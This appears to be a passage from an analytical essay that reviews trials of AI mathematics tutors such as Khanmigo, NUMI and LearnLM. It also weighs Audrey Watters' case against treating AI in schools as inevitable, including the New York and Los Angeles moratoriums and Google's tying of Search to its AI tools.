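Khan Academy had changed the product by the time the results came out, and Khanmigo now appears within the exercises. A student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement, but after a wrong answer, Khanmigo automatically offers to work through the problem. All of Khan Academy's partner school districts are due to use this version in the 2026–27 school year. Khan told Barshay that he plans to give students credit for correcting a mistake with Khanmigo's help. Google has also supplied interactive visual aids built with its Gemini model, which Carter (2026) announced in August in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*.

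The Tennessee trial ended before the redesign reached its schools, so it cannot show whether the new version works. Discouragingly, when Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after a page loaded, starting on 29 January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. The new version may still do better, because it offers help right after a mistake, which is better timing, and credit gives students a reason to accept it.

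Khan Academy has published encouraging results from its own tests. When it gave Khanmigo a summary of a student's recent right and wrong answers, students were 3.4 percent more likely to solve the next problem unaided. A similar test, in which Khanmigo offered to review earlier skills the student had not mastered, produced a gain of 2.7 percent. But the next problem came in the same session and on the same skill, so these tests do not show what students remember a week later.

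### Tutors that start the conversation

A second experiment in Hamilton County did isolate the effect of AI. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school students a single class period on NUMI, a practice program built for the study. A randomly chosen half had an AI tutor, and the rest used the same program without one. After a wrong answer, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, while the AI tutor automatically guided the others through the problem with questions. In a separate random split, half of all the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

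The AI tutor slowed students down, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later they took a short test without AI. Among students who had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practiced. This was about as much as the practice itself added, but the result is only marginally significant. The tutor made no clear difference for students who could move on freely. The three-in-a-row rule didn't help on its own either, though it made students practice more.

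*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a smaller trial in Britain with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Eedi is a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When a student got a question wrong, the platform gave either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with hardly any editing.

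Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time after a chat drafted by LearnLM, 60.7 percent after a chat with a human alone and 56.2 percent after a hint. The lead over human tutors could be due to chance, since the margin of error includes zero, but the lead over hints is unlikely to be.

Tutors could change LearnLM's drafts, so the study did not test a chatbot working alone with a child. They most often changed drafts to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. Some students may have replied because they thought a person was waiting.

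In both experiments, students got help after a mistake without having to ask. Watters sees building in a tutor as a way to force an unwanted product on people. She may be right, but these results suggest that building it in may also get some students to learn from it.

### Other trials of AI tutors

Several studies have found larger benefits where people did work with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Henkel and colleagues in eleven Ghanaian schools, in which students used a mathematics chatbot on WhatsApp in two school sessions a week and gained about 0.36 SD. *StudentBench* (2026), an experiment with 2,383 adults, found that AI tutoring on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, produced gains equivalent to expert human tutoring at far lower cost. Adults who take part in a study are a poor guide to how twelve-year-olds in a remedial class would do. Still,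 these results show that Watters is too strong in calling the odds of success for AI tutors "non-existent".

More students might also use a tutor that their own teacher assigns. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics website available to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the students did at least two problems a week and scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not assigned at random, so the keener ones may have done more problems. Only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week.

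Students who use a tutor more don't necessarily learn more. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a study in which Robinson and colleagues assigned human tutors to encourage elementary students to use a literacy program. The students used the program more, but their achievement didn't improve.

It isn't even clear that a tutor should withhold answers. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. These students were older than most Khanmigo users, but Musall's frustrated geometry students might also have preferred to get the answers immediately.

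Walker and colleagues found 52 studies of generative AI in education strong enough to show cause and effect, with mixed results for student learning. Only five of the 32 studies they added in November 2026 tested student tools in American schools below college level, and the evidence does not yet show whether any gains last. Susanna Loeb, who co-wrote the review, said in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that researchers' biggest finding about AI tutors is that "the take-up is very low".

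### Whether AI tutors do harm

In her April newsletter, Watters also warned that AI is making students dependent on it for thinking. The Tennessee trial offers little support for this, since its students seldom used the tutor and so were unlikely to become dependent on it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students that offers more support. Students who practiced mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 SD below the control group on an exam without it. Students whose version acted as a tutor scored about the same as the control group. The tutor version's restrictions seem to have prevented the harm without improving exam scores.

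A trial at the University of Maryland is more worrying, because the harm came from a tool meant for teaching. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates whose instructors were randomly assigned to add an AI tutor to their courses or not. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the tutor. Participation in the course's online system fell by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, but that estimate is less certain. The researchers suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities.

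This is the strongest evidence for Watters' fear, though it concerns college students with a different tutor. It also shows the value of testing first. Maryland's provost had asked for the trial before giving the tutor to all 40,000 students. Khan Academy released Khanmigo before anyone knew whether it helped, and Khan told Barshay he doesn't regret that because he is confident Khanmigo did "no harm". The Tennessee results don't contradict him, but they arrived three years after the launch.

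## Watters' case against the claim that AI in schools is inevitable

The University of Maryland could test its tutor because its provost was willing to wait. Supporters of AI in schools often say that waiting is pointless because the technology is here to stay and students without it will fall behind. Watters attacks the claim that AI in schools is inevitable in several newsletters.

### From a prediction to a right to refuse

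In *Present Company Excepted*, Watters (2026) points out that "Generative AI is here to stay" is a prediction, not a fact. Few technologies last forever. Sometimes the culture changes, often the money runs out, and sometimes people decide together, through politics, to spend their time and resources on something else. She most wants readers to remember this last possibility.

She is also suspicious of the prediction's purpose. An industry official had told the news site EdSurge that teachers who weren't working hard at AI were failing their students, because within three to five years every business would expect AI skills. In *Automating Mistrust*, Watters replies that the industry has talked this way about the "jobs of the future" for decades. She argues that anyone who calls a technology inevitable is asking people "to give up any say we might have over that technology".

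If the future is still open, people can say no. In *The Right to Say "No"*, Watters describes a 2025 conference at Duquesne University as the first technology event in her more than 15 years of writing about education where "no" was a respectable answer to computing. She says objections at most such events turn into a discussion of how to use the technology for good.

The word "whoever" makes the claim too broad. A mother who is certain that her son will have a chatbot on his phone may want stricter rules at school for that very reason, and she isn't asking anyone to give up a say. But Watters is right that it doesn't follow from such a forecast that schools can only adapt. That conclusion can also be self-fulfilling, because a superintendent who believes that every other district is buying AI will probably buy it too, which gives the next superintendent one more example to follow.

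The argument shows only that schools may refuse. Whether they should depends on the evidence about learning, and on what students would have instead.

### What Watters denies and what she concedes

"Inevitable" can mean that language models will continue to exist. Watters calls this speculation, but she agrees that we can't go back to before ChatGPT, since nobody can return to 2017 and block the paper that introduced the design behind today's models. She is right that technologies end, but this gives opponents of AI little hope, because people usually drop a technology for a newer one, and whatever replaces today's chatbots will probably be more capable AI. A financial crash wouldn't remove the models either, because anyone can download and run some of them.

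"Inevitable" can also mean that students will use AI whatever their schools do. Watters responds mostly by disputing that people are enthusiastic about AI. She answers "Sure Jan" to surveys that find AI everywhere in education, and says that outside the industry there is apprehension, revulsion and "a whole lot of indifference". She cites no figures to counter the surveys. The low use of Khanmigo fits her account of indifference, but it is little evidence about the chatbots that students choose for themselves. She doesn't deny that students choose to use chatbots, and in October she linked to a *Wall Street Journal* report on middle schoolers who were seeking out AI friends.

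Watters flatly denies that schools must adopt AI. Shah, Stroupe and colleagues make the same distinction in *Refusing Educational Technology*. They grant that the spread of generative AI through society is "virtually impossible to stop", but deny that schools therefore have to adopt it. Similarly, nearly every adult carries a smartphone, yet many schools still keep them out of lessons.

### What refusal involves

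Shah and colleagues define refusal as keeping a technology out where people can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. They accept that some ed-tech is useful, so they would not refuse all of it. Watters is less selective, writing "Stop it everywhere" at the end of *The Right to Say "No"*, where she links to a campaign against AI in the Malden schools.

Shah and colleagues suggest different forms of refusal depending on how much power a person has. A teacher can teach students that not using a technology is a legitimate option, and have them examine why companies want AI in schools. One teacher, whose district required training sponsored by an AI company, joined other teachers and university researchers to find out whether the product would help with a real problem in her teaching. Superintendents can run small pilots before they sign long contracts, and school boards can insist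 on independent, peer-reviewed evidence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who refuses can be reprimanded or lose their job.

Some of what this definition counts as refusal is ordinary caution. Maryland's trial would count, even though the university was considering the tutor for all its students. But the broad definition can still be useful, because a school board is more likely to accept a demand for evidence than a permanent ban.

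The essay argues against "critical optimism", the belief that people can steer a harmful technology towards good ends with the right safeguards. One of its examples is a university syllabus that accuses language models of bias and the outright theft of labor, then encourages students to use them. Watters noticed the same habit at conferences.

Shah and colleagues would like education to resemble medicine, where researchers test a new drug for years before doctors can prescribe it. But a drug stays the same during testing, while Khan Academy had redesigned Khanmigo before the Tennessee results came out. A school board that waited for independent evidence on the current version might never get it. It would be more practical to make companies test each major version themselves, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the students, and publish the results.

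### The pauses in New York and Los Angeles

In early 2026 Watters went to a public meeting with New York City's schools chancellor, where a coalition of local groups was handing out leaflets for a two-year moratorium on AI. In her account, which the education historian Diane Ravitch reposted, she asks "what's the rush?" and calls AI in schools an experiment on children that few people want.

On 2 September New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) reported that it covers elementary and middle schools in the country's largest school system. The announcement, which Hetzscholdt (2026) reposted, applies the moratorium to any generative AI that students themselves use, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, in the 2026–27 school year. This affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the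 total. The city also barred companion chatbots, which act as a friend, in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots, and all high school students will get classes on AI twice a year. A group that includes students, parents, teachers and unions will study the results and recommend what to do next.

Los Angeles, the second-largest district, went further on the same day. It stopped all students from using generative AI for 2026–27 while it reviews its policy. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, as Merod explains in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). The district had once been enthusiastic about AI, and in March 2024 it launched its own AI platform, "Ed" (Blume, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, 2026). It had promised that Ed would revolutionize how schools met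 individual needs, but the platform later failed.

These decisions refute the claim that schools can only adapt to AI. If the country's two largest districts can keep chatbots away from most of their students, smaller ones can too. But both measures are temporary and restrict use by students, not teachers. New York is also running pilots, which would make little sense if it had rejected AI for good.

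Officials can ban AI, just as they can buy it, without the public debate that Watters says the inevitability claim shuts down. New York acted after a campaign by parents. In Los Angeles, however, software began blocking AI tools on the district's laptops and tablets, which The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) called a surprise to the school board and parents.

### Google's condition

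Google sells or gives American schools more technology than any other company. In August 2026 it switched on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its learning management system. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* notes that the change affected only schools that already let students use other Gemini tools. But Google had not asked those schools, and several administrators found out afterwards. Google defended itself in Education Week by saying that it had announced the plan in June and that districts could turn Gemini off at any time.

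After an outcry, Google changed its policy on 3 November. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reports that Google's AI tools and Google Search will both be off for school accounts until an administrator turns them on, and that a school that refuses the AI tools will not get Search either. *Google will let schools turn off AI* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027. A Google vice president said the company believes "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms". Google gives a technical reason for tying the two together, which appears in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

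The technical reason may be partly true, since Google also uses AI to rank search results. But Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Los Angeles had disabled the AI summaries in Google's results on school devices, so students can evidently search without the most visible AI feature.

Watters (2026), in *The Work Ahead*, accuses Google of forcing schools to use AI. A critic whom Rogelberg (2026) quotes in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* used the same word. The word is a little strong, because schools can use another search engine, and critics had wanted AI to be off by default. Still, a district whose software and student accounts come from Google would find it inconvenient to refuse, and Google chose to make refusing more inconvenient. A company that was sure schools would adopt AI anyway would have less reason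 to make access depend on allowing it. Google's decision is better evidence for Watters than her general remarks about how technologies end, because it shows a company working to produce the outcome that others call inevitable.

The terms on which AI enters schools are also open to dispute. Keierleber reports that 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate Google. Microsoft has accepted contract terms that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, wrote for school districts. They forbid the company to train AI models on students' data, and a district can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks them. About two dozen districts have expressed interest, and Anthropic has also accepted the terms. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address what AI does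 to children's learning. She has a point, but a contract that a district can enforce gives it more protection than a company's assurance.

Watters finds further support in the November midterm elections. She said "I told you so" to people who had insisted that everyone loves AI, and took the results as proof that many voters hate it. Elections can't prove that, because candidates disagree about dozens of things, and a voter who dislikes data centers or billionaires may have no opinion about an AI mathematics tutor.

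### Authoritarianism, eugenics and teachers

In *The Right to Say "No"*, Watters also calls AI inextricable from fascism, eugenics, war and environmental destruction, and says that it "bends" towards the end of teaching as a profession. She bases much of this on documents that a congressional committee released from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Epstein was interested in both eugenics and AI, and she says his friends included Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, prominent AI researchers who also worked on education.

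This is guilt by association, because facts about Epstein's circle aren't evidence of how an AI tutor affects a child learning fractions. Watters could have made a better case from the history of testing, since several pioneers of American intelligence tests were eugenicists and the first teaching machine came out of the testing business. Even that history would only be a reason to check whether software sorts children unfairly, as some products may. She has stronger evidence in a report she links to about a Texas startup that profits from book bans by identifying "problematic material" for schools. In that case, software is helping officials control what children read.

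*To Dismantle Democracy, You Subvert Public Schools* (Watters, 2026) offers a more persuasive version of this argument. She argues that ed-tech has moved control of schools from the public to private companies, which now manage much of their infrastructure, curriculum and testing, and that schools lose their own expertise as a result. Google's policy is a good example, and this criticism of it doesn't depend on calling Google fascist. The effect on teachers is less clear. A school that buys its lessons may come to value teachers less, but she gives no evidence there that AI has reduced their number, and one of their largest unions has chosen to bargain over AI instead of rejecting it.

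Watters' argument against inevitability does not depend on her larger charge that AI bends towards domination whatever its users intend. A conservative school board that cares about local control could accept every step of the argument, and so could someone who thinks AI tutors are harmless but not worth the money. The larger charge even weakens the argument, because if it is true, AI's effects are inevitable, which is the kind of claim Watters tells her readers to distrust.

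### What students could lose

The most practical objection to a ban is that students get around it. In a survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, more than half of those whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to using it on a personal device. In EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026), Yvette Renteria, the organization's chief program officer, compares bans to abstinence-only sex education.

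The chatbots on students' own devices are more likely to just give the answer, as ordinary GPT-4 did in the Turkish trial, where it lowered exam scores. If a school blocks all AI, including a tutor that holds back answers, some students could be left with only the worse tool. But the survey also implies that a large minority did not switch, and it doesn't show how much the others used AI afterwards. It is also weak evidence about New York, where most of the children under the moratorium are not yet teenagers.

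Renteria supports a pause for now. Her colleagues spent months testing leading chatbots while posing as teenagers, and she says they have not yet found one that is valuable for children's learning. In the meantime, she wants schools to teach AI literacy, meaning how the technology works, where it goes wrong and how to use it responsibly.

The case for AI literacy is strong, especially for children whose parents can't explain AI at home. But teaching it doesn't require giving every student a chatbot. A teacher can put a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and ask the class to find the mistake. Shah and colleagues also want students to study the technology, provided they learn that they can decline to use it. The argument from jobs is weaker, because a ten-year-old in 2026 will start work in the mid-2030s at the earliest, probably with tools very different from today's.

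In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Jaime Casap, who promoted classroom technology at Google for 15 years, worries about the students who lose help. He concedes that most ed-tech has not earned anyone's trust, but he says Amira has. It listens to young children read aloud and notes where they stumble. New Mexico's previous screening test flagged 45 percent of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, often because English was not their first language. Amira flagged 16.7 percent, which is close to national estimates.

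That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Amira flagged the right children. A test that picked one child in six at random would match the national estimate just as well. Casap also compares the backlash to refusing measles vaccines, which is unfair to the parents. The science he calls settled is about how children learn to read, while many parents objected to what the company might do with recordings of their children's voices. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the test over that question.

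He is right that the word "AI" covers very different products. The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles don't apply to Amira, but he fears that other states will copy them less carefully. This objection counts against "Stop it everywhere" but hardly applies to Shah and colleagues, who would judge each product separately.

Casap also argues from his own childhood. He grew up on welfare in New York with a mother from Argentina and learned English at school, and he says that teachers sorted children like him by gut feeling. If students like him, or those whose families can't afford a tutor, don't use software, they may not get a good teacher instead.

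### What should replace it

Watters has begun to challenge her own side, and in *Present Company Excepted* she asks people who are pushing back against AI and ed-tech to say what they want instead. She distrusts nostalgia for a childhood before smartphones, which she considers largely invented, and warns that calls to return to it easily become politically regressive. She sees nothing backward about books and paper, but she doesn't want schools to replace screens with "the same bad shit, just in analog form".

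She also asks critics to notice that teachers do most of the work when technology arrives in schools, and will do it again when it leaves. New York announced limits on screen time together with its moratorium, but Watters points out that some schools have no printed textbooks to fall back on, and some of those never had any. Teachers in these schools may have to find or write replacement material.

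Watters' own plan begins with schools' dependence on the technology giants. She wants critics to ask why learning management systems appeal to administrators, and how the testing and technology industries came to want the same data about children. These are good questions, but mostly about what to dismantle. She also calls for "a progressive vision for education" but doesn't specify what it would include.

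Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, had made this complaint about an earlier Watters essay on universities. He more or less agreed with the essay, including its view that a return to oral exams and handwritten tests would be an unimaginative response to AI. But he found it hard to say what it would mean in practice to reorient institutions towards "human flourishing", as she proposed. He thought hiring more teachers, researchers and librarians would not be enough without a change in what the institutions are for. His own suggestion, to focus less on knowledge and more on "community and connection", is no easier for a school to budget for.
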